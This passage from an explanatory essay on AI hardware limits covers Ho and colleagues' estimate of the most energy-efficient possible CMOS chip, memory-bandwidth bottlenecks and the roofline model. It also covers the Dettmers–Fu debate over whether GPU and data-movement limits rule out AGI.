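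Two-dimensional semiconductors, sheets one molecule thick, could allow shorter gates because a gate controls a very thin channel more easily. The 2020 prototype behind Epoch AI's limit had a fin of molybdenum disulphide 0.6 nanometres thick. In 2025 researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai built a 32-bit processor from 5,900 transistors made of the same material, but it ran at only kilohertz speeds.

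Carbon nanotubes conduct electrons very well and could work at a lower supply voltage. That would reduce heat, since halving the voltage cuts the switching energy to a quarter. Markov cautioned in 2014 that new devices with better individual properties often run into problems with scale, faults and wiring. Zhirnov and colleagues suggested that even a different kind of electronic switch might not do much better than the best silicon, because it would face the same limits on cooling.

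## How little energy a silicon chip can use per calculation

Heat limits how fast a densely packed chip can run, so its speed depends on how many operations it gets from each joule. This is already true of AI chips. *Joule is FLOP* (Liu, Mo and colleagues, 2026) points out that when a chip runs near its power cap, the time a calculation takes is roughly the energy it uses divided by the cap. Even moving data in the background can slow the chip down, because it uses some of the available power.

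In a 2023 paper, Ho and colleagues estimated the efficiency of the best possible CMOS chip. Their central estimate is 4.7 × 10^15 4-bit operations per joule. The estimate covers digital chips that work at ordinary temperatures and lose the energy of each switch as heat, so it does not apply to reversible chips like Vaire's.

### Transistors, wires and leakage

The first loss comes from switching transistors. The energy per FLOP is

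E_transistor = Q_S × N_T,

where Q_S is the heat from one switch and N_T is the number of switches per FLOP. Ho and colleagues put Q_S between 3 × 10^-20 and 10^-18 joules, or 10 to 350 times Landauer's minimum, because a reliable bit needs a higher barrier than a barely distinguishable one. For N_T they use the range of 30 to 3,000 given earlier. Such wide ranges are best summarised by the geometric mean, the square root of the product of the two ends. That gives 1.7 × 10^-19 joules per switch and 300 switches, or 5.2 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP.

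The second loss comes from wires, which many earlier estimates neglected. In present chips, sending a single bit across the chip takes about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10^-15 joules), while a whole 16-bit FLOP takes about 150. The energy per FLOP for charging and discharging wires is

E_interconnect = C_L × L × N × V²,

where C_L is the capacitance per metre, L the average length of a wire, N the number of wires charged per FLOP and V the supply voltage. Ho and colleagues assume one wire per switch, so N has the same range as N_T.

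The capacitance of wires on a chip has stayed at about 2 × 10^-10 farads per metre in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022. Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold reduction, to 2 × 10^-11 farads per metre, which is very optimistic. *Solid-state transcapacitor, a new gain element for logic, memory and interconnects* (2026) gives the capacitance per metre of a pair of wires as πε₀/ln(d/a), where ε₀ is the electric constant, d the distance between the wires and a their radius. By this formula, two bare wires in a vacuum, four radii apart, would have a capacitance of 2 × 10^-11 farads per metre. Wires on a chip are embedded in solid insulation and have neighbours on every side, both of which increase capacitance.

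They estimate wire length from the H100. If a tenth of its transistors switch in each cycle and wires use all of its 700 watts, each transistor has about 240 nanometres of wire, five times the 48-nanometre distance between neighbouring gates. They apply the same ratio to future chips. The industry's roadmap expects a gate spacing of 38 nanometres by 2037, which gives 190 nanometres of wire per transistor. Their smallest conceivable transistor, 2.5 nanometres wide, would have 12.5 nanometres of wire.

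That smallest transistor has a gate 0.5 nanometres long, about the width of one repeating unit of a silicon crystal. Zhirnov and colleagues' 2003 model gives a minimum of 1.5 nanometres, which at the same proportions means about 38 nanometres of wire. Using that as the lower end would reduce the operations per joule by about a quarter. For a silicon channel with a barrier of 0.1 electronvolts, *Minimum Energy of Computing* gives a minimum of about 4.5 nanometres. That means about 110 nanometres of wire, which would roughly halve the operations per joule.

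The theoretical minimum voltage is (2kT/e) ln 2, where e is the charge of an electron. That is 36 millivolts at 300 kelvin, but at that voltage a transistor would carry only four times as much current when on as when off. Some researchers found that energy use is lowest at about 0.2 volts, and others that practical chips need 0.5. Ho and colleagues choose a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. Lower voltages also cause more errors. *Synthesis of signal processing algorithms with constraints on minimal parallelism* (2025) notes that correcting them, or repeating a calculation and taking the most common result, uses up part of the energy saved.

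The third loss is leakage, which Ho and colleagues leave out of the final model. Eighty billion transistors of an older type, each leaking 10 billionths of an ampere at 0.65 volts, would waste 520 watts. The same number of transistors would waste about 0.01 watts with the leakage reported for some FinFETs. At the central estimate, a chip doing 10^15 4-bit operations a second would use 0.21 watts, so the FinFET leakage would add only about 5 per cent.

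This argument is weakest at low voltage, because a fast chip with a low supply voltage also needs a low threshold voltage. Lowering the threshold by 0.24 volts would increase leakage 10,000-fold, to far more than the 0.21 watts used for computing. Ho and colleagues list leakage at low voltage among the things a better model should include.

### How the losses combine

The middle values for the wires are a capacitance of 6.3 × 10^-11 farads per metre, a length of 49 nanometres, 300 wires and 0.24 volts. They give 5.5 × 10^-17 joules per FLOP, almost the same as for the transistors. Adding the two gives 1.07 × 10^-16 joules per FLOP, or 9.3 × 10^15 FLOP per joule.

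Ho and colleagues instead ran a simulation that repeatedly drew each input at random from a range, with values spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. They let some inputs vary together, since nobody knows how voltage, wire length and capacitance are related at the limit. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10^15, about half the figure obtained by using the middle value of each input. It is lower because the larger of the two losses largely determines the total in each draw, and the larger of two uncertain values tends to be above the middle.

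The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction. One standard deviation therefore covers 9 × 10^14 to 2.4 × 10^16 operations per joule. (The paper's own range for wires alone, 1.5 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^18, doesn't follow from its inputs, which give 2.4 × 10^13 to 1.3 × 10^19. Its discussion of leakage uses about 10^19.)

To compare the estimate with an H100, Ho and colleagues divide it by 16, because a 16-bit multiplier has 16 times as many gates as a 4-bit one. The result is 2.9 × 10^14 16-bit operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10^12. Allowing for a factor of five either way gives a range of 41 to 1,040 times, close to the "50 to 1000x" in their summary. They conclude that there is a 50 per cent chance that efficiency will stop improving before it reaches 207 times the H100's.

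Real chips gain less from lower precision than the factor of 16 implies. Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip released in 2024, does 2.25 × 10^15 16-bit operations a second. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's newer Rubin chip does 3.5 × 10^16 4-bit operations a second, 3.5 times as many as chips of the B200's generation. The older chips therefore do about 10^16 4-bit operations a second, only 4.4 times their 16-bit rate. At roughly 1,000 watts, such a chip could become about 130 times more energy-efficient at 16 bits, and 470 times at 4 bits, before reaching the central estimate.

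### The gap to Landauer's limit

At 4.7 × 10^15 operations per joule, each 4-bit FLOP uses 2.1 × 10^-16 joules, enough for about 74,000 bit erasures at Landauer's limit.

At the middle values, each of the 300 switches uses about 60 times Landauer's minimum to be reliable, so together they use the energy of 18,000 erasures. Charging the wires takes another 19,000. The total of 37,000 then doubles because of the spread in the simulation. A multiplication of two 4-bit numbers has only eight bits of input, so almost all of the gap comes from the way CMOS circuits do the calculation, and very little from Landauer's limit.

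An earlier forum post, *The next AI winter will be due to energy costs*, underestimated this gap. It calculated that a transistor made in 2020 used 1,175 times Landauer's minimum energy per switch, and concluded that computing could become about a thousand times more efficient within roughly 20 years. Allowing for wires and other losses meant that efficiency would stop improving after 10 years instead. One reader calculated that a games console would then need as much energy per FLOP as the minimum for erasing about a million bits, and thought this was too much. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies 1.2 million for a 16-bit FLOP, even on the best possible chip.

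According to the post, a thousandfold improvement in efficiency would allow a GPT-4 and perhaps a GPT-5, after which AI would need better algorithms or enormous budgets. OpenAI had released models with both names by 2025, using chips that fell far short of that efficiency. Developers used more energy and better algorithms instead.

### What a gigawatt could do

NVIDIA says that a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 Rubin chips performs 1.4 × 10^21 4-bit operations a second. Ten such data centres would use a gigawatt and perform 1.4 × 10^22 operations a second.

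A one-gigawatt site at the central estimate would perform 4.7 × 10^24 calculations per second if all its power went into the chips, but in practice much of it goes elsewhere. Epoch AI estimates that servers built around Nvidia's GB200 use 1.53 times as much power as their graphics processors alone, that switches and other computing equipment multiply this by 1.14, and that cooling and electrical losses multiply it by a further 1.4. The site therefore uses 2.44 times as much power as its processors, which receive about 410 megawatts of the gigawatt.

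| One-gigawatt site | 4-bit operations per second | 16-bit operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Rubin chips, on Nvidia's figures | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^21 |
| Chips at the central estimate, same overheads as GB200 | 1.9 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^23 |
| Ratio | about 140 | about 75 |

Training GPT-4 took on the order of 10^25 operations. At 16 bits and full utilisation, the Rubin site could do that many in 1 hour and 44 minutes, and the site at the ceiling could do them in 83 seconds.

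Ho and colleagues also estimate that a training run using as much energy in a year as the whole world used in 2021, about 5 × 10^20 joules, could perform about 10^35 16-bit operations, some ten billion times as many as GPT-4 needed. Cost would become a problem before energy supply did. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, a dollar buys 3.6 × 10^7 joules, enough for about 10^22 operations at the efficiency ceiling. The electricity for 10^30 operations would therefore cost at least $94 million, and for 10^35 about $9 trillion.

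### Which assumptions carry the result

The next table shows how the estimate changes when one input varies and the others stay at their middle values. With all inputs at their middle values, the estimate is 9.3 × 10^15 operations per joule.

| Input and range | FLOP/J at the low end | FLOP/J at the high end |
|---|---|---|
| Switches and wires per FLOP, 30 to 3,000 | 9.3 × 10^16 | 9.3 × 10^14 |
| Supply voltage, 0.1 to 0.6 V | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.6 × 10^15 |
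| Energy per switch, 3 × 10^-20 to 10^-18 J | 1.6 × 10^16 | 2.8 × 10^15 |
| Wire length, 12.5 to 190 nm | 1.5 × 10^16 | 3.7 × 10^15 |
| Capacitance, 2 × 10^-11 to 2 × 10^-10 F/m | 1.4 × 10^16 | 4.4 × 10^15 |

The number of switches per FLOP has by far the largest effect because it multiplies both losses. It depends on how specialised the chip is. If a tenth of an H100's 148,000 transistors per 16-bit operation switch in each cycle, the chip uses 14,800 switches per 16-bit operation, or about 925 per 4-bit operation after dividing by 16. The middle value of 300 therefore requires a chip with only a third of the H100's overhead. A chip that could only multiply might get closer to 30.

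The share of transistors that switch, known as the activity factor, matters less. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes a test in which Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied matrices of the same size on Nvidia's A100, first with fixed values and then with random ones. The random values took 67 per cent more power and ran about 4 per cent slower, so each operation used about 74 per cent more energy. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) suggests that more bits flip from one cycle to the next when the inputs are random. The extra energy would add significantly to an electricity bill, but the difference is small compared with the hundredfold range in the number of switches.

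Lower voltage contributes most to the expected improvement. Ho and colleagues assume about one volt when they work out the H100's wire length. From that starting point, the middle values reduce capacitance 3.2-fold and wire length 4.9-fold, while the lower voltage reduces energy 17-fold because energy depends on the square of the voltage. If chips stayed at the roadmap's 0.6 volts, they would perform 3.6 times fewer operations per joule than at the middle voltage, and the room for improvement would shrink from 207-fold to about 60-fold.

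The estimate also omits the energy used to fetch data from separate memory chips. For an H100, *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (2026) gives 11.68 picojoules per bit fetched and 0.52 picojoules per 16-bit FLOP, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 360 FLOPs. This makes little difference to programs that reuse each number many times, but others would fall far short of the ceiling.

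### How long the remaining room would last

The long-term improvement in operations per joule is called Koomey's law, after Jonathan Koomey. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives a doubling time of 1.57 years and reports that the energy per operation fell from about 100 joules in the 1940s to picojoules in recent AI chips. Ho and colleagues cite a slower doubling time of 2.7 years since 2000.

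Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) found that the energy efficiency of AI chips doubled about every two years. *To Store or To Regenerate?*, by Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), found that the energy per 16-bit operation fell by 31 per cent a year, a 45 per cent annual rise in efficiency. Nvidia's P100 used 14.14 joules per trillion operations in 2016, the A100 used 1.28 in 2020, and the B200 used 0.44 in 2024. Efficiency rose elevenfold in the first four years, when Nvidia introduced tensor cores, but only threefold in the next four.

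The B200 does about 2.3 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. The central estimate of the ceiling is 130 times that, or seven doublings away. The years below are based on the assumption that efficiency keeps rising at a constant rate until it reaches the ceiling.

| Yearly improvement | Doubling time | Ceiling five times lower | Central estimate | Ceiling five times higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (trend found by Zheng and colleagues) | 1.9 years | 2033 | 2037 | 2041 |
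| 40% (Epoch AI) | 2.1 years | 2034 | 2038 | 2043 |
| 31% (from A100 to B200) | 2.6 years | 2036 | 2042 | 2048 |

The slowest rate fits the newest chips best. On Nvidia's figures, a complete Rubin site does 1.6 × 10^12 16-bit operations per joule. A site with B200 chips and the overheads above would do about 9.3 × 10^11, so efficiency rose about 1.7-fold in two years, or 31 per cent a year. At 4 bits, it rose more than threefold. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* finds little or no room to shrink number formats below 4 bits, so that source of improvement may not last. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) argues that better transistors alone no longer provide enough improvement, and that more of it must now come from precision, memory design and software. Progress would probably also slow as chips approached the ceiling, in which case they would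 reach it later than the table shows, if at all.

*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* gives a much higher minimum for CMOS, around 100 femtojoules per operation, and cites Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu in support. But their central estimate is 0.2 femtojoules for a 4-bit operation and 3.4 for a 16-bit one. A B200 uses 440 femtojoules per 16-bit operation, so a minimum of 100 would leave room for only a fourfold improvement in efficiency. At 40 per cent a year, chips would reach that limit by 2028.

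### Ways past the ceiling

Ho and colleagues exclude several technologies that break at least one of their assumptions but could still use much of the industry's existing equipment. Analogue in-memory computing breaks two of these assumptions, since it is not digital and does not separate memory from logic. It stores each number in a matrix as the conductance of a tiny component in an array. Applying a voltage to a component produces a current equal to the voltage times the conductance, and currents that meet in a wire add up, so the array multiplies and adds without moving the stored numbers. Converting the currents back into digital values takes energy, however, and noise limits the precision.

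IBM researchers reported in *Nature* in 2023 that an analogue chip with 35 million memory components achieved up to 12.4 × 10^12 operations per joule. This is about nine times an H100's 16-bit figure, close to a B200's 4-bit figure, and 1/380 of the digital ceiling. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) argues for new analogue devices and points out that brain-inspired chips made from digital CMOS are still subject to the limits of CMOS. *Solving the compute crisis with physics-based ASICs* (2025) argues more broadly for specialised chips that let a physical process do the calculation, but reports no measurements.

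Light can carry data over long distances without charging a wire. According to Hashrate Index, Nvidia claims that a network switch with built-in optics is five times as power-efficient as its earlier ones. On Epoch AI's figures, computing equipment outside the servers uses about 12 per cent of the electricity a site uses for computing. If all this equipment became five times as efficient, the site would use about 10 per cent less power.

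The American company Lightmatter reported in *Nature* in 2025 that its photonic processor, which computes with light, performed 65.5 × 10^12 16-bit operations a second on about 80 watts. That is 8 × 10^11 operations per joule, still only a little over half the efficiency of an H100.

Cooling lets ordinary transistors switch at a lower voltage because their electrons have less thermal energy. If a chip at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, could run at a voltage 3.9 times lower than at 300 kelvin, its switching energy would fall 15-fold. Including the energy used by an ideal refrigerator would multiply the chip's energy use by 3.9, leaving a 3.9-fold reduction overall. With a refrigerator a third as efficient, the overall reduction would be 1.6-fold.

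Superconducting logic needs much lower temperatures. At 4.2 kelvin, even an ideal refrigerator uses 70 joules to remove one joule of heat. Researchers at Yokohama National University, who built a small 4-bit processor from superconducting switches, estimated in 2020 that the switches would use about an eightieth of the energy of 7-nanometre transistors, including the energy for refrigeration. That estimate is for individual switches, and a large superconducting computer with enough memory to run an AI model might not keep the same advantage.

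Thermodynamic chips use random electrical noise, which other chips have to suppress, to draw the random samples that some AI models need. Normal Computing, an American company, has published results from a circuit board with eight coupled cells that drew random samples and inverted small matrices. Another company, Extropic, makes a larger claim with less hardware evidence. It projects that its design could generate simple images with about one ten-thousandth of the energy a graphics processor uses, based on simulations and a model of the full system.

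## Dettmers and Fu on whether hardware limits rule out AGI

Ho and colleagues' ceiling leaves out the energy a chip uses to fetch data from separate memory. In December 2025, Tim Dettmers, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, argued against AGI based on the resources needed to move data. His essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen* concludes that graphics processors have almost stopped improving and that AI has one or two years of scaling left. Dan Fu of the University of California, San Diego, replied the same month that today's AI systems use only a small part of their chips' capacity.

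### Why fetching a number costs more than multiplying it

Almost every computer keeps its programs and data in a memory separate from the processor. The mathematician John von Neumann described this arrangement in 1945, and it lets one processor run any program. Manufacturing also keeps the two apart, because factories make DRAM, the usual main memory, with a different process than fast logic. Data therefore has to travel to the processor, and the connection can limit the machine's speed. Computer scientists call this limit the von Neumann bottleneck.

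A cache is a small memory on the processor chip that reduces traffic to and from main memory by holding copies of recently used data. A program that needs the same number again soon can read it from the cache. Most processors have several levels of cache. Dettmers points out that the levels all use the same technology, and that the larger ones are slower because they are further from the circuits that calculate.

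Moving data farther also takes more energy. In 2014 Mark Horowitz of Stanford University published a table of the energy used by operations on 45-nanometre chips. Multiplying two 32-bit numbers took about 4 picojoules. Reading 64 bits took 10 picojoules from a small cache, 100 from a large one and 1,300 to 2,600 from main memory. Fetching one 32-bit number from main memory therefore took about 180 to 350 times as much energy as a multiplication. The H100's ratio for 16-bit numbers, given in the previous section, is no better, at about 360.

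A program can avoid most of this data movement by using each number many times. Multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices takes two billion FLOPs but involves only three million numbers, counting the result. If the caches work perfectly, the chip does almost 700 FLOPs for each number it moves.

### The roofline model

The roofline model, which researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced in 2009, shows whether arithmetic or memory limits a program. The program's speed can be no higher than

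min(P, I × B),

where P is the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the number of FLOPs the program does for each byte it fetches. On a graph, the limit rises in proportion to I and then stays flat at P, like the outline of a roof. An H100 has a peak of 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s at 16 bits and a bandwidth of 3.35 × 10^12 bytes per second, so the roof becomes flat at 295 FLOPs per byte.

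Suppose an H100 runs a language model with 30 billion parameters, the numbers the model learned in training. At 16 bits each, they take up 60 gigabytes. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the chip has to read every parameter once and do about two FLOPs with it, or one FLOP per byte. Reading the parameters takes 18 milliseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.06 milliseconds, so the chip produces 56 tokens a second and uses 0.3 per cent of its peak speed. Doubling the memory bandwidth would double the number of tokens per second, but increasing the peak FLOP/s tenfold without changing the memory would not increase it.

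Serving many users together raises utilisation because the chip can read each parameter once and use it for all of them. With 100 users, reading still takes 18 milliseconds, the arithmetic takes 6, and utilisation reaches 34 per cent. At about 295 users, arithmetic becomes the limit. But each user still waits at least 18 milliseconds per token. Reiner Pope, head of the chip start-up MatX, described this minimum delay in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel.

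Long conversations are harder to speed up. The model stores intermediate results for each conversation in a key-value cache and must reread them for every new token. Users cannot share these data, so each additional user adds to the data read from memory. In the transcript published as StationLM's *Reiner Pope*, Pope says the memory used in AI chips is "not getting hugely better".

Nvidia's specifications show how its bandwidth has grown relative to arithmetic.

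| Chip | Year | 16-bit FLOP/s | Memory bandwidth (bytes/s) | FLOPs per byte needed to reach peak speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 2.1 × 10^13 | 0.73 × 10^12 | 29 |
| A100 | 2020 | 3.1 × 10^14 | 1.6 × 10^12 | 200 |
| H100 | 2022 | 9.9 × 10^14 | 3.35 × 10^12 | 295 |
| B200 | 2024 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 8 × 10^12 | 281 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 4 × 10^15 | 22 × 10^12 | 182 |

Between 2016 and 2022, arithmetic became 47 times faster while bandwidth rose less than fivefold. Since then bandwidth has grown faster than 16-bit arithmetic, but the gap has not closed for programs that use numbers with fewer bits. To reach its peak speed at 4 bits, a Rubin chip has to do about 800 operations on each number it fetches, compared with 590 for an H100 at 16 bits.

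### Dettmers's argument

Dettmers begins with the premise that computation is physical. He argues that useful computing requires bringing distant pieces of information together and then combining them. Smaller transistors let computers combine information with little time and energy, but he says the time and energy needed to move it grow with the square of the distance. Delay along a plain wire does grow this way, because resistance and capacitance both increase with length. But energy grows only in proportion to length, and so does delay if the wire has repeaters. A weaker version of the premise still holds, because storing four times as much data in a flat memory doubles the distances the data must travel.

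He says that a chip with 10^19 FLOP/s would be easy to make but useless, because memory could not supply data fast enough. If it reused each piece of data as many times as an H100 must, it would need 10,000 times an H100's memory bandwidth. But the chip would not be easy to make, since at an H100's energy efficiency it would use about 7 megawatts.

Dettmers also considers the transformer, the design behind most large language models, close to physically optimal. Its layers alternate between local calculation and attention, which gathers information from the rest of the text. He thinks computing requires both operations and that the transformer does each in the simplest way, and he expects little improvement from further changes to attention. He does not calculate how far the transformer is from optimal.

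Dettmers also claims that, in general, linear progress requires exponential resources. In physics, he says, experiments cost billions of dollars and yield less than cheaper ones once did. New ideas in a mature field also tend to refine old ones, so their benefits overlap. Applied to AI, this means that each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computation by some factor. Each gain therefore takes more computation than the last, but the rule does not set a level of ability at which gains must stop.

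Dettmers's most specific premise is about hardware. He writes that GPU performance per cost reached its maximum around 2018, and that later gains came from features that manufacturers could add only once. He lists 16-bit arithmetic, tensor cores, high-bandwidth memory (stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor), circuits that move blocks of data while the processor does other work, 8-bit arithmetic and 4-bit arithmetic. Dettmers, whose own research identified the most efficient low-precision formats for running models, argues that below 4 bits designers can save memory only by slowing computation, or speed up computation only by using more memory.

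Half of the listed features came before the supposed peak, so they cannot explain how chips kept improving after it. The P100 had 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and Nvidia introduced tensor cores in 2017.

Dettmers expects some further gains from arranging chips better within racks and data centres, especially from moving key-value caches efficiently. He thinks these gains will run out in 2026 or 2027. Better memory and packaging would still help, but he does not expect them to change the overall outlook.

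Dettmers concludes from these premises that scaling has one year left, or perhaps two. He accepts that larger models perform better. But he argues that developers used to get steady progress for roughly steady increases in cost because exponential improvements in GPUs offset the exponential demand for computation. Without better GPUs, he says, the cost of each step grows exponentially until developers cannot pay it.

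This account overstates how much better chips contributed to past growth in training computation. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance*, which combined two datasets of GPUs, found that FLOP/s per dollar rose 32 per cent a year, doubling about every two and a half years. The computation used in training runs grew 4.2-fold a year, so other sources, mainly larger budgets, accounted for more than threefold growth a year. If GPUs stopped improving but those other sources kept growing at the same rate, training computation would still triple each year. Money is a harder limit than hardware. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that hardware for the second phase of xAI's Colossus data centre cost nearly $10 billion, and that a thousandfold increase in computation would probably cost at least a thousand times more. Investors would be reluctant to risk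 such sums without knowing the return.

### What he means by AGI

Dettmers defines AGI as a system that can do everything people can, including physical work, which he calls the largest part of the economy. A program that could do every job done at a computer would not qualify. His case against AGI therefore depends heavily on robots. He argues that robots improve with data much as language models do, but that data from the physical world cost too much to collect. Factories have already automated the work that suits machines, and many of the remaining tasks, such as sewing sleeves onto shirts, are not worth automating.

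These claims are about data and economics, so GPU speed would make little difference to them. Even if they are right, they show that general-purpose robots would be unprofitable, not that nobody can build them.

Dettmers gives a limit on hardware but doesn't estimate how much computation AGI would require, so he cannot show that one or two more years of scaling would be too little to build an AGI without a body.

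### Fu's reply

Dan Fu leads work at Together AI on kernels, the small programs that carry out individual operations on a GPU. In his essay *Yes, AGI Can Happen*, he accepts that hardware has real constraints but denies that AI is near them. According to the summary in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), leading training runs achieve only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak FLOP/s, and systems that serve users often achieve less than 10 per cent. Fu sees room for better software and for training in 4-bit arithmetic. He adds that today's models do not yet reflect the newest hardware, because developers trained them on older chips, before clusters of 100,000 or more of the newest GPUs were available.

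One of his examples is DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese language model from December 2024. It uses 37 billion parameters for each token, and its developers trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual estimate of six FLOPs per parameter per token, this training took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. DeepSeek reported using 2.66 million chip-hours for this stage on the H800, a version of the H100 with the same arithmetic speed. Each chip therefore averaged 3.4 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is 17 per cent of the chip's peak speed with 8-bit numbers, which DeepSeek used for most of the arithmetic, but 35 per cent of its peak with 16-bit numbers. Utilisation can look low simply because a new number format has doubled the peak and the rest of the system has not sped up as much.

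Multiplying Fu's factors together shows how much growth they would allow. The table starts from a training run like DeepSeek's, with 2,048 chips at 20 per cent utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic. The last column shows how long training computation takes to grow by the same factor at 4.2-fold a year.

| Change | Gain | Years of growth |
|---|---|---|
| Utilisation rises from 20 to 40 per cent | 2 times | 0.5 |
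| 4-bit arithmetic replaces 8-bit | 2 times | 0.5 |
| Rubin chips replace H800s, at equal precision | 8.8 times | 1.5 |
| 100,000 chips replace 2,048 | 49 times | 2.7 |
| All four together | about 1,700 times | 5.2 |

The increase in utilisation and the change to 4 bits together give a factor of four, or about one year of growth. Even perfect utilisation would raise this only to ten, or 1.6 years. Both gains can happen only once, and 4-bit arithmetic is the last item on Dettmers's list. Most of the factor of 1,700 comes from newer chips and larger clusters. The newer chips are evidence against Dettmers's claim that GPUs have stopped improving, but the larger clusters show only that developers can spend more.

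Fu's factors therefore put the limit later but don't remove it. The delay could still matter a great deal, because if AGI needed a few hundred times as much computation as DeepSeek-V3, the limit would come too late to prevent it. Fu doesn't estimate how much computation AGI would need in the summary either, so his factors show that larger training runs are possible but not that they would produce AGI.

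Low utilisation when serving users is weaker evidence of slack. In the roofline example, a chip serving one person used 0.3 per cent of its peak because it was waiting for memory, the constraint Dettmers describes. Better kernels cannot make the memory faster, but software can generate more tokens each time the model's parameters are read. In speculative decoding, which Together AI uses, a small model guesses several tokens ahead and the large model checks them all at once. If three guesses are right on average, the large model reads its parameters once for every three or more tokens.

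Dettmers also expects better software for serving models. He thinks it could let small operators run a model of about 300 billion parameters as efficiently as OpenAI or Anthropic runs its own. But he sees this as a danger to the leading companies, because their expensive data centres would no longer give them an advantage.

In January 2026, the two discussed their essays in *The End of GPU Scaling?*, an episode of The MAD Podcast. Dettmers again stressed memory movement and Fu unused capacity. They agreed more about what AI can already do. Fu said that AI agents had crossed a threshold even in writing GPU kernels, one of the hardest kinds of programming, and compared using them to managing interns. Dettmers wants agents to write more than 90 per cent of code and text. He has said that an AI model generated over 95 per cent of the text of *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, mostly from his dictation.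 So his prediction that AGI will not happen is compatible with AI doing most office work under human direction.

### When data movement limits training

Dettmers gives no calculation for his estimate of one or two years. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, calculate the scale at which data movement starts to limit training. They use a simplified model that includes most of a transformer's arithmetic to estimate how large a training run can be if it must finish in three months.

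Larger runs need more GPUs, and dividing the work among more of them reduces how much each can reuse its data. Suppose each GPU multiplies two n-by-n matrices of 16-bit numbers. It does 2n³ FLOPs and moves at least 6n² bytes to or from memory, so it does at most n/3 FLOPs per byte. An H100 can reach its peak speed only if n is at least about 890. Splitting the same job among eight times as many GPUs halves n and doubles the bytes moved per FLOP.

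GPUs also have to exchange results. In data parallelism, each group of GPUs holds a copy of the model and processes part of a batch of text, and then the groups combine their updates to the model. Each group receives about two numbers for every parameter. For a model with a trillion parameters at 16 bits, that is 4 terabytes per batch, however little text the group has processed. Giving each group more text per batch would reduce the traffic per token, but a model learns less per token when batches are very large.

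Developers can also divide individual matrices, the sequence of layers, or the specialised parts of a model among GPUs. With any of these methods, each layer must still wait for the output of the layer before it, and each batch must wait for the previous batch to update the parameters. Adding GPUs cannot reduce the time signals take to pass through this sequence.

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph find that, with H100s and most of the networking then in use, utilisation begins to fall noticeably for training runs above about 10^28 FLOPs. That was a hundred times the largest run at the time and about three years away if compute grew 4.2-fold a year. Specialised high-bandwidth connections would raise the threshold to about 10^30 FLOPs. At about 10^31, delays make it impossible to finish a run in three months. Better connections might extend the limits by up to two orders of magnitude. Going further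 would require larger batches or models with fewer, wider layers, and they warn that both may be hard.

Their simplified model leaves out some data movement, so real training runs would probably reach the limits sooner. But a very different training method could avoid these limits.

The slowdown would start in about 2027, close to the date Dettmers gives for the end of scaling. But the final limit is a thousand times higher than the level where the slowdown starts, and a lack of power would stop training runs from reaching it. At 40 per cent utilisation, the one-gigawatt Rubin site described in the previous section could do about 5 × 10^27 16-bit operations in three months. A run of 10^28 would need two such sites. A run of 10^31 would need 2,000 gigawatts, about a tenth of all the power people now use, or about 230 gigawatts with only 4-bit arithmetic.

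### GPUs since 2018

The table compares two Nvidia chips, the V100 and the B200, to test the claim that performance per cost peaked around 2018. The V100 came out in 2017 and already had tensor cores. The last column assumes that a V100 cost $10,000 and that a B200 costs $30,000 to $40,000, the range that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave CNBC in 2024 for chips of that generation.

| Measure | V100 | B200 | Improvement | Improvement per dollar |
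|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 FLOP/s, without tensor cores | 1.6 × 10^13 | 7.5 × 10^13 | 4.8 times | 1.2 to 1.6 times |
| Memory bandwidth, bytes/s | 0.9 × 10^12 | 8 × 10^12 | 8.9 times | 2.2 to 3 times |
| 16-bit FLOP/s, with tensor cores | 1.25 × 10^14 | 2.25 × 10^15 | 18 times | 4.5 to 6 times |

Dettmers is nearly right about ordinary FP32 arithmetic, which has barely become cheaper, but wrong about the arithmetic that AI uses. A dollar buys about five times as many 16-bit operations on a B200 as it did on a V100 in 2017, even though both chips have tensor cores and use the same number format. His premise fits better if it means that progress now takes more money and energy. A B200 uses about 1,000 watts and a V100 uses 300, so operations per joule rose only 5.4-fold. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) likewise finds that performance gains have generally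 come with higher prices and energy use, and describes specialisation as a way forward that may be temporary.

Rubin, the newest chip in the bandwidth comparison, continues the trend. It does 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations per second as a B200 and has 2.75 times the bandwidth. If a V100 cost $10,000, a Rubin chip would have to cost $320,000 to give the same 16-bit performance per dollar as in 2017.

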